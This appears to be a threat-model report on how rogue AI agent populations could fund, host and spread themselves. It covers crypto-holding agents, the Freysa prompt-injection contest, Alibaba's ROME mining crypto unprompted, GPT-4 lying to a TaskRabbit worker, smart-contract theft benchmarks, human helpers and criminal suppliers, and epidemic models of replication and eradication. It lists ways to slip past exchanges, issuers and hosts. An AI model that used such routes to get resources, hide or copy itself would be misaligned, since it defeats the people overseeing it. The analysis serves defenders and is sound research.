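Truth Terminal was the first AI system to become famous for having money. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released the bot on X in 2024. He built it on an open-weight Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in Bitcoin. The bot had written that it wanted the grant partly for "a chance to escape into the wild", according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025).

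In October an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new memecoin, which is a token that people trade as a joke or a bet. The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT immediately, without prompting from Ayrey. The token's market value passed $400 million, and the bot's 1.93 million GOAT were worth more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki.

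The bot never controlled this fortune. Ayrey stated that he managed the wallet, and he later privately sold the holdings of another token, Fartcoin, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. He presumably also paid for the compute, and he could have switched the bot off at any time.

The money came from one rich admirer and from people betting that a token's price would rise. The bot helped by being good at attracting attention, but a rogue agent could hardly use that skill while trying to stay hidden. The $832,000 was also a value on paper, because selling a large holding of a joke token tends to push its price down.

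### Freysa

Freysa, released in November 2024, was a game in which people paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a pot of money. It was instructed never to give the money away, and anyone who talked it into doing so won the pot. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pot, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*.

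The winner persuaded the model that its function for paying out the prize was for approving incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function and sent the player $47,316. By then 195 people had sent 482 messages. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison, who inspected the published code, considered the game in effect a cash-prize contest in prompt injection, which means tricking a model with text.

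The players supplied nearly all the money, and the developers ran the software and could have stopped it. People would try the same kind of trickery on an agent that handles its own funds, but without paying fees, and one successful attempt could empty its wallet.

According to onchainlu's *Freysa*, the developers moved Freysa's private keys, in a later design, into secure hardware meant to prevent anyone, including the operator, from reading them. If the hardware works as intended, the operator cannot take the agent's money but can still turn off the machine it runs on, whereas Ayrey could do both with his agent.

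### The agent-token platforms

From late 2024, many people launched AI agents, each with its own token. The two main platforms were ElizaOS, a free framework for building agents, and Virtuals Protocol, a managed service. On Virtuals, each agent receives a digital certificate that doubles as its wallet. Its token first sells at a price set by a formula, and moves to an open exchange once its market value is high enough. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026).

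*Eliza* (2025), a paper by the developers of the agent framework ElizaOS, put the combined market value of projects using it above $20 billion on 1 January 2025. Market value is the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it doesn't measure what the agents earned. Many of the agents could not have spent money, because ElizaOS offers blockchain trading only through optional add-ons.

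Later figures are much smaller. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals, at $409 million, accounted for about 90% of their combined market value. Most tokens for individual applications had market values below $1 million. The paper concludes that agents seeking economic returns have mostly speculated on tokens instead of providing useful services.

People still launched the agents, bought the tokens, and ran or rented the servers, which were needed because most of the computation happens off the blockchain. Whoever hosted an agent could stop it, although its token would keep trading.

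### Automaton and agents that buy servers

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that he claimed was the first to cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement. The project, Conway Research's *Automaton*, is a free harness that creates its own wallet when it starts and pays for its server and model use from the balance. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and does less, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it is supposed to rent a new virtual machine, fund a second agent's wallet, write that agent's starting instructions and let it run.

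A person still has to install the software, write the first instructions and supply the starting money, and can add more money with a single command. The servers belong to Conway Cloud, and Wen said he had bought machines for it. Most of the available models are commercial ones such as Claude and GPT, so their makers could cut an agent off. The second agent depends on the same cloud and models as the first, so adding agents would not protect the population from a shutdown by Conway.

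Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the claim of "sovereign" AI because the models run on the servers of highly centralized companies, Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reported. He also thought it bad for the world to put more distance between humans and what AI systems do.

The project's website claimed that the first automaton was already running and earning. Neither Wen nor anyone else seems to have published accounts showing an automaton making a profit or paying for a second agent from its earnings. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article posted under the name of Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud, gives a balance of about $7.61 after more than 230 hours of running. Nobody has verified this figure, and the money could have come from customers or from whoever set the agent up. In August 2026, Pplware's *Até onde pode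 ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* still described Automaton as an experiment.

The purchasing does seem to work. A few days before Wen's announcement, Roland Bewick reported that his OpenClaw agent had used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy model credits for a second agent, which was then put to work on marketing for Alby, a wallet company. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* presents this as the first case of one agent creating another. If Bewick's account is right, an agent can already obtain everything a personality self-replicator needs without showing identification. However, no one has shown that the agent earned the money in the wallet.

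*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of servers that would cover its costs by distributing files. One person starts the first server, and each later server inherits its economic settings from its parent. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, which can show that the code works but not that real customers would pay enough to keep the network running.

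### Payment systems built for agents

Card payments suit agents poorly because each one carries a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which is more than the few cents an agent may be paying. A newer standard, x402, lets a website charge a program for each request, usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar).

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted these payments on one blockchain, Base, over the 30 days to early August 2026. They found 11.64 million, worth about $639,000 in total, or 5.5 cents each on average. The 84,314 sellers took in less than $8 each on average that month, from only 16,892 buyers. If the sellers had no other costs, the whole sum would rent about 875 A100 GPUs for the month at $1 an hour each.

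*Can an AI agent pay for itself*, published on the funding site Manifund, gives a lower count. It looked only at services in the public x402 registry and found about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68% of it through one gift-card service. The median listing made two cents a month. The two counts cover different things, which probably explains much of the twentyfold gap, but neither suggests a market that could support many agents.

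The Manifund author had also run an agent that looked for work. It submitted 50 entries for bounties, which are public offers of payment for a task, and took first place twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from bounties humans had posted, and it never sold anything to another agent. The agent behind samiopenlife did worse. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* reports that all five of the agent's sources of income failed within 40 days. Both accounts are self-reported, though people with a failed experiment may be more inclined to publish honest figures than people with a product to sell.

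Agents also waste money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real funds to spend through x402 on 76 research questions and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often by paying twice or paying above the list price. Chen and colleagues estimate that waste ranged from $21 to $71 of every $100 across the models. These figures include money spent on research that produced poor answers, so an agent that only rents servers would probably waste less.

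### Mining at Alibaba

ROME, an Alibaba agent model, tried to mine cryptocurrency, with no investors or customers involved. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team met urgently after the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which had flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of mining.

The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular times, they checked the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had started the actions behind the alerts itself. It had not been asked to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks did not require it.

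Alibaba owned the hardware and could end the training run, so the agent was never beyond control. The researchers do not report what the mining earned or who would have received the coins. They describe the behavior as a side effect of training by trial and error, and it is unclear whether the model was pursuing money for any purpose. The case shows that an agent can divert compute without a person suggesting it. The agent's network traffic exposed the activity, which a company with weaker monitoring might have missed.

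### Flawed smart contracts

A bug in a smart contract can let a stranger withdraw the contract's funds without doing work for a client or needing a bank's approval. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can exploit such bugs on copies of blockchains, where no real money moves.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) is built from 541 real attacks. The best exploitation score was 43.7%. The most profitable agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. That is an average of $287,000 per case, enough to run an agent on a rented A100 for about 15 years at the higher price. The average is probably misleading, because a few very large thefts usually account for most losses in this kind of crime.

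The test also leaves out the search for new flaws, because every contract in it had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. A rogue agent would have to find an unknown flaw in a contract that still held money, before human thieves or the owners did. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMBench's developers, whose earlier test had 120 flaws, concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. Owners can run the same models on their own code before they publish it, but they don't always do so, and an agent needs to succeed only occasionally. Theft from contracts therefore looks like a more plausible way to fund a population than anything agents have sold so far.

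### How close this is to self-funding

Most of the large sums came from speculation. People bought GOAT and the platforms' tokens because they expected to sell them for more, and an agent cannot rely on such income to pay next month's rent. Income from work is far smaller and consists of some bounties and many payments of a few cents. None of these agents has publicly shown that it meets the break-even condition.

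They are precursors in a narrower sense. Software can hold money without a bank, and at least one agent has apparently bought what a second agent needed. Other people and companies can still interfere at several points:

- Exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers. An agent that pays for everything in coins can avoid this step.
- Some wallet companies hold the key on the customer's behalf and can refuse a payment. An agent that keeps its own key doesn't need them.
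- Issuers of stablecoins can freeze the coins at a given address. This includes USDC, the usual currency of x402, so the best-known payment system for agents runs largely on money that a company can block.
- Model providers can close an account, unless the agent runs an open-weight model.
- Hosting companies can shut down a server regardless of the agent's balance, as Qu and colleagues point out.

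These controls have gaps. Marino and Juels note that some exchanges check identities poorly and that criminals still launder money through stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them. Coins such as Bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them, and in 2024 a US appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not property that the Treasury can block under sanctions. But the ledger is public, so investigators who link one address to an agent can follow its payments to the companies that rent it servers. The agent can move its money in minutes, but it would also have to find another host that accepts coins without checking who its customers are.

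## People and criminal markets that could help rogue agents

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay for things, but it needs a person to show a passport or plug in a computer. A helper with a legal identity can open accounts, register a company and sign contracts such as leases. If they have a bank account, they can also turn coins into ordinary money and take payment from clients who don't use cryptocurrency.

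A helper can also supply hardware and electricity. A gaming PC drawing 500 watts around the clock uses 365 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $60 at typical US household prices. Renting a similar graphics card costs about $350 a month. No cloud company can shut down a machine in someone's spare room, and its owner can ignore complaints, restart the agent after a crash and keep a backup.

Some people might help because they care about the AI. Others might do a paid job without knowing who the client is. Criminals would want a share of the money, and hobbyists or governments might host agents on purpose.

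### Believers

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published edited conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google said its review did not support his claim, put him on leave and later dismissed him. Lemoine and the Washington Post documented the case in detail, but it involved only one person. It shows that someone who believes an AI is sentient can work at the company that holds its weights, although Lemoine does not seem to have tried to copy LaMDA's weights.

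The campaign to keep GPT-4o was much larger. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 X posts that used the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and a language model sorted them by content. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts, made over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers coded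 the posts by hand, and about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That would be about 190,000 people, based on a 2025 estimate of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. A petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures in February (GovTech, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, 2026).

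Nearly all of these people were asking a company to keep running its product, which is very different from hosting an agent in secret. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another model. One petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), did ask OpenAI to open-source the model. Publishing the weights would have made it impossible to retire GPT-4o completely.

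The first protest kept the model available for six more months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers this a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned for emotional rapport can influence its users to oppose its removal.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) documents chatbot users helping AI personas spread in a way that resembles replication. Lopez searched Reddit by hand for users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and who posted on its behalf. Many spread what she calls seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files describing a particular persona so it could continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half the time they produced the intended kind of persona, even on GPT-5.

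Lopez recorded 115 cases and guesses that the true number is between 2,000 and tens of thousands. The cases multiplied in April 2025 and tailed off in August, which she attributes to the removal of GPT-4o. The removal can't be the whole explanation if the model came back within days, though many users suspected that OpenAI had altered it. The evidence comes from her search alone, and she admits that she is not very organized about collecting data.

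Readers also disputed the word "parasitic". Lopez uses it only where the persona harms the user, but thinks most cases qualify, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. One reader replied that people who think they are helping a fellow being in trouble are misguided altruists, and another found the claim that most cases are harmful unsupported. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One simple prediction is that text people like to copy becomes more common, which is a case of natural selection.

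These users did the copying for free, whereas a personality self-replicator would have to do its own. But the personas mostly ran on models that companies controlled, and Lopez reports none that had its own money or hardware. If there were 20,000 such users and 1% to 2% owned a graphics card able to run a capable model, they could host agents on 200 to 400 machines, and committed believers could buy more. Lopez has started archiving persona files and has offered to run the personas together if she finds funding.

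### Workers who don't know the client

The best-known case of an AI using a hired worker comes from the GPT-4 system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing group later became METR, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

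GPT-4 acted less autonomously in this episode than many retellings suggest. A researcher carried out its actions on the web and gave it hints, and it had only one exchange with one worker. In the same tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources by itself.

In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman launched with the stated purpose of letting AI agents hire people. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) repeats a similar figure from the company. Fewer people are probably available. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarizes an investigation of the site by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher named Christopher Helm downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found that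 more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that none showed a completed booking.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the jobs instead of the profiles, and its figures partly agree with Helm's. One listing can seek hundreds of people, and on 20 February the site's 303 public listings offered 12,049 places. The more than 11,000 job ads in early reports, such as Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, may therefore have been places. People had applied almost 51,000 times, but the requesters seem to have filled only about 295 places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled.

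Software posted 99 of the 303 listings through the site's automated channels, though Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were operating it. The site labeled the posters of all 99 as human, so a worker could not tell whether the client was a person or an agent.

By the end of May the site had more listings, but few came from declared agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 labeled the requester as human and 72 as an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already canceled more than half of the listings. Two rival sites were nearly empty and remained so in August.

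A few agents appear to have used the service. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, made no money in two days. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

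Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings (17%) for abuses such as fraud and impersonation, with one false positive. The site was not using such rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat these measurements on other platforms and over time before generalizing from them.

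Nearly half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample involved tasks in the physical world. A rogue agent could use such a service to hire strangers for short errands, such as collecting a document or photographing a building. Hiring someone to keep a computer running for months would be riskier, because that person would have more time to get suspicious of their unknown client.

### Criminal suppliers

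Specialized criminals already sell other criminals many of the things a rogue agent would need. Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them. Money launderers move stolen funds into accounts where criminals can spend them. Access brokers break into company networks and sell the way in.

Laundering is by far the largest of these trades. Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language market on Telegram where launderers advertised, had handled at least $27 billion when Telegram closed it in May 2025, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic. Traced payments to access brokers seem to total millions of dollars a year. Nobody has a good total for bulletproof hosting, because many hosts also have lawful customers.

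Some of this demand has long been visible on ordinary websites. Older research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts.

Nobody has publicly documented any of these businesses selling to an AI agent that was acting for itself. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because sellers often know their customers only by a pseudonym and accept cryptocurrency. Money launderers would be especially useful to an agent that supported itself through fraud.

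A criminal has little reason to partner with a rogue agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, use it for fraud and keep all the income. The agent would have to offer something the criminal couldn't get that way, such as a large sum of money or a model running on stolen weights. Even then, the criminal might steal it. Whoever controls a server can usually read the wallet key and copy the files stored on it, and an agent cannot go to the police or threaten anyone in person.

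Bulletproof hosts mostly rent ordinary servers, which can host a website or send commands to hacked machines but lack the GPUs to run a capable model. These servers would suit a personality self-replicator better than an agent that carries its own weights.

### Hobbyists and governments as hosts

Some people would host agents out of curiosity. People already install Automaton and give it starting money. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can switch it off, so that copy is not strictly rogue. But if hundreds of people each host a copy, and the copies can replace those that go offline, no single host can stop the population.

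A government could help rogue agents by leaving them alone because they mostly harm other countries. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs on similar terms. There is no public evidence that any government has sheltered a rogue agent. Agents that a government directs as a weapon are less relevant here because they are not rogue.

### Whether helpers make a population hard to remove

Helpers can keep a population going even when defenders remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves. If people launch new agents at a steady rate and the reproduction number is below 1, the population settles at

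number of agents = launches per month × average life in months ÷ (1 − reproduction number)

If people launched ten agents a month, and agents lasted a month on average and had a reproduction number of 0.5, the population would level off at about 20. Removing all 20 would help only briefly, because people would launch more. But the population would stay at about 20 unless its reproduction number rose, and it would die out once people stopped launching agents.

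Helpers could also raise the reproduction number by supplying machines that last longer or accounts that the agents couldn't open themselves. This is the more dangerous effect, and it is limited by how many people are willing to help and how long they can keep helping.

Each additional helper might also talk or get caught. If 50 people help and each has a 2% chance of being exposed in a given month, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64% in the first month and more than 99% within six months. The exposures may not be independent, since helpers who know each other can expose each other.

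A recent criminal case shows how useful a human helper can be and what the helper risks. Christina Chapman kept laptops running at her home in Arizona so that North Korean IT workers could pose as US residents and hold remote jobs. She gave them an American address, hardware and electricity, much as a host would for a rogue agent. The scheme reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million in about three years. Investigators then searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. It is unsettled whether the law would treat someone who hosts a rogue agent as harshly.

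The damage from one exposed helper depends on what investigators find. A seized machine could hold the agent's memory, its payment addresses and its messages to other copies, and each of these could lead investigators to more copies. Hired workers also leave records. Requesters asked for proof of identity in 31% of the listings YeckehZaare examined and for photographs in 37%, and Helm was able to download RentAHuman's database without a password.

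Believers would be easy to find if they behaved like the ones documented so far. Those believers used a public hashtag, posted on open forums and included a contact address in their press release (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). They had no reason to hide, since campaigning for a chatbot is legal. People hosting a dangerous agent would presumably be more careful, and they would also find it harder to recruit others.

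Mehta and Deshkumar cite research showing that anonymous criminal markets reliably reappear after police shut them down. Much of Huione Guarantee's business moved to similar markets within weeks of its closure. Customers can still lose a great deal in a shutdown. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline. Any agent running on those servers would have stopped, even though other hosts were still in business.

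## When a population grows or dies out: viruses, invasive species and cancer

Money, stolen machines and helpers matter to a rogue population because they change how fast it gains copies or how fast it loses them. Let *b* be the rate at which each agent makes working copies, and *d* the rate at which defenders, breakdowns and unpaid bills together remove it. Then

growth per day = (b − d) × number of agents

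The reproduction number R is the birth rate b divided by the death rate d. A population grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune yet.

R shows whether a population will grow or shrink, but not how fast. With R at 1.25, a population doubles every three and a half hours if each agent makes a copy an hour, but only every five weeks if each makes a copy every ten days. A population can also shrink slowly. If agents copy themselves every ten days and last eight days, R is 0.8 and their numbers halve about every 28 days. A thousand of them would take roughly nine months to fall to one, and they could do harm throughout that time.

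### Whether a new population takes hold

Even when *b* is larger than *d*, a new population can die out by bad luck while it is small. The next thing that happens to a lone founder is either that it makes a copy, with probability b/(b + d), or that something removes it, with probability d/(b + d). Let *q* be the chance that its whole line eventually dies out. Removal ends the line at once. A copy leaves two agents, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

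q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b, and when *b* is larger than *d* the correct one is d/b. If there are *n* founders, all *n* lines must die out, so

chance of extinction = (d/b)ⁿ

*Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* applies the same reasoning to an outbreak that starts with several patients. The table shows the chance that a population survives.

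| d/b | R | 1 founder | 10 founders | 50 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By this formula, ten founders have the same chance of establishing a population whether they start together or years apart. If people keep releasing agents with an R of 1.25, about one release in five takes hold, however many failed before it. The formula also shows how much early removal helps. With ten copies running at an R of 1.25, the chance that they all die out is 11%. Removing seven of them raises it to 51%, even if defenders never find the other three.

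The formula holds only if the copies are alike and independent. Suppose nine in ten agents end up on machines they can't spread from, and the tenth makes 20 copies. R is still 2, but a population started by one agent survives about 8% of the time instead of 50%. Copies that share a hosting company or a flaw in their harness can also all fail on the same day, so ten copies may be hardly more likely to survive than one.

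Cooperation among agents could matter more. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. When the benefit of being in a group is strong enough, a population grows if it is above a certain size and shrinks if it is below it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to agents that get better at breaking into computers as more of them cooperate. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so its R is 0.5. The success rate rises slowly with group size, and R reaches 1 at about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that a thousand of them were safe.

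The threshold of 463 agents is illustrative and depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. Halving that benefit in the formula raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 86. Nobody has measured how much cooperation helps agents add more agents. OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

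Crawley and Tanaka also assume that one joint success lets every member add copies, and that a large group is no easier to catch than a small one. The first assumption might be true of a stolen login to a big cluster, but not of gaming PCs that agents break into one at a time. The second is doubtful, since heavy agent activity took down OpenAI's Artifactory service in July 2026 and led staff to investigate.

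### Unchecked doubling and a limited stock of machines

Alongside its replication experiment, Palisade Research published a simulator that uses the experiment's success rates and copying times to project how copies would go on to copy themselves. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or about one every 53 minutes. The researchers call the figure an upper limit because the simulator has an unlimited supply of machines that are as easy to break into as those in the laboratory.

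To keep up Opus's pace, the scenario also requires every copy to be as capable as Opus, but in the experiment Opus installed copies of Qwen, a weaker model.

After another twelve hours at the same doubling rate, there would be 169 million copies, far more than the number of computers that could run them. Perhaps 500 to 1,500 of the gaming PCs that could run a small model seemed within an agent's reach. A population doubling every 53 minutes would fill even 1,500 machines in a little over nine hours.

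Growth would slow before then, because more and more attempts would hit machines that already had a copy. If there are *K* suitable machines and *N* of them are occupied, only a share 1 − N/K of attempts finds a free one. The curve starts out like unchecked doubling, bends, and levels off at

number of agents = K × (1 − d/b)

With 1,000 machines and d/b at 0.8, the population settles at 200. Faster copying moves this plateau up towards *K* but never past it.

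*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same formula to malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Even if operators detected and cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, the infection would settle at 37% to 58% of agents, depending on the model. These projections are based on measured infection rates and assume that a cleaned agent can be infected again. If owners also fix the weakness, fewer agents can be infected, and the infection can die out.

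Replication was much slower in a real test than in the simulator. The experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* ran 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for a week each time, and copied itself to an average of 20. At the simulator's rate of one doubling every 53 minutes, it would have filled the network in under five hours. The comparison is rough, because the worm used a smaller model and the network had a mix of machines, including household devices that can't run a model.

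### Viruses

Epidemic theory predicts that defenders don't have to protect every machine. If a share *v* of the suitable machines is immune, R falls to R × (1 − v), so the population shrinks once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, more than two thirds of the machines must be immune. Defenders usually make a computer immune by patching it, which means installing an update that closes a security hole.

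A patch gives narrower protection against an AI agent than a vaccine gives against a virus. Earlier computer worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching those holes stopped them. The experimental worm worked out an attack for each machine, and it read public security notices to exploit three flaws published after its model's training had ended. A machine is immune to such a worm only if it has no flaw that the worm can find, and it may not stay immune when a better model comes out.

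Smallpox is the one human disease that people have eradicated. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980. Several conditions made this possible:

- The virus lived only in humans, so it had no animals to return from.
- Patients had an obvious rash and mostly infected others after falling ill, so health workers could find them and vaccinate the people around them.
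- One dose of a cheap vaccine gave long protection, and the virus changed too little to escape it.
- Rival governments cooperated, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

Rogue agents would meet few of these conditions. They would have reasons to hide, and hidden cases make a disease harder to stop. *Treatment failure and the threshold of disease extinction* shows how carriers without symptoms raise the reproduction number above what visible cases alone would produce. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, and the campaign against polio that began in 1988 is still unfinished.

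An agent based on an open-weight model also has something like an animal reservoir, because the model's weights remain on public download sites and private disks after the last running copy is gone. Smallpox virus stored in a laboratory infected and killed a woman in Birmingham, England, in 1978, after the last natural case of the disease.

A virus uses the machinery of the cell it enters, and instructions can spread through existing agents in a similar way. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), malicious text traveled between people's AI assistants inside shared documents and reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in larger environments. The text needed no new hardware because people were already paying to run the assistants. But each assistant still has an owner who can switch it off, so carrying the text doesn't by itself make the assistants a rogue population.

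Agents that carry their own model are also far more demanding than viruses, because few hosts have the hardware they need.

### Invasive species

Many introduced plants and animals die out, but people keep introducing them, and a later attempt may succeed. About 100 starlings released in New York in 1890 and 1891 became established after several earlier releases in North America had apparently failed. An invader may also stay scarce for decades before it spreads. Gardeners brought the Brazilian pepper tree to Florida in the 19th century, and few people considered it a problem until the mid-20th century.

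This predicts that rogue agents will fail repeatedly on a small scale, and that these failures will be poor evidence about the next attempt. A long quiet period wouldn't be good evidence of safety either, because a better open-weight model or a newly discovered flaw could raise R for agents that had barely been surviving.

Records of eradication campaigns suggest that acting early matters a great deal. Rejmánek and Pitcairn surveyed attempts to eradicate weeds in California (in *Turning the tide*, eds. Veitch and Clout, 2002). The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007) reports that these attempts eradicated almost every infestation under one hectare, about 30% of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% of those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose so steeply with area that Rejmánek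 and Pitcairn thought success unlikely above 1,000 hectares. The rates for large infestations may overstate the chances of success, since people presumably tried only where they saw some hope.

Eradication depends on how easily a population can be reached as well as on its size. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* reports that the odds of eradication fell sharply on steep slopes. The computing equivalent would be machines behind home routers or in countries that don't cooperate.

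*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* finds that campaigns against plants, insects and microbes are likely to succeed only if they start within about four years. Four years is four generations of an annual weed. An agent that copies itself every ten days would go through four generations in 40 days, though this conversion is only a rough guide.

In 1999, Australia caught an invasive mussel early enough to eradicate it. Divers found the black-striped mussel in a marina in Darwin, probably within six months of its arrival, and the authorities closed off the water and treated it with bleach and copper sulfate. This killed the mussels and most other life in the treated water. Shutting down a whole hosting company to remove a few agents would similarly harm its other customers.

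The biggest difficulty for defenders is preventing re-entry. According to *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, the most important factor in any eradication is whether people can stop the species from coming back. Nobody can do this for an agent that anyone could set up again from a public download, so defenders could remove a particular population but would have to stay ready for the next one.

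The next most cited factors are the size of the infestation and how long seeds survive in the soil. Backups and switched-off machines that still hold an agent would act like seeds, so defenders would have to keep looking for years after the last active copy disappeared. Dormancy would delay extinction but not prevent it if R is 1 or less, counting the copies that dormant agents make after they restart. *Superinfection and the hypnozoite reservoir for Plasmodium vivax* proves a similar result for a malaria parasite that lies dormant in the liver, which is certain to go extinct when its R is 1 or less.

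A weed spreads mostly into nearby ground, so searchers can draw a boundary around it and work inwards. That approach fails for AI agents, because their copies can be on four continents within an afternoon, as Palisade's four-machine chain nearly showed. On the other hand, a cloud company can inspect and shut down thousands of its own machines remotely.

### Cancer

A tumor grows from the body's own cells. It prompts the body to build blood vessels that feed it, and the immune system often tolerates it because its cells resemble normal ones. The closest parallel among AI agents is a rogue deployment, in which agents run on the developer's own compute among many legitimate agents. After the July attack, one version of the model that OpenAI thought it had shut down kept running with little traffic for six more days, much as a few cancer cells can survive an operation.

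Cancer treatment can also fail because of variants that existed before it began, and the same could be true of efforts to remove rogue AI agents. A tumor one centimeter across contains roughly a billion cells. If one cell in ten million resists a drug, about 100 resistant cells are present on the first day of treatment, and they regrow after the others die. Doctors therefore combine drugs, because a cell that resists two at once is far rarer. Defenders could likewise close accounts, patch machines and freeze money in the same week instead of one after another.

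A population of 1,000 agents with the same rate of resistance, however, would have only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a resistant member. Digital copies are also normally exact, so resistance would come mostly from agents that change themselves on purpose.

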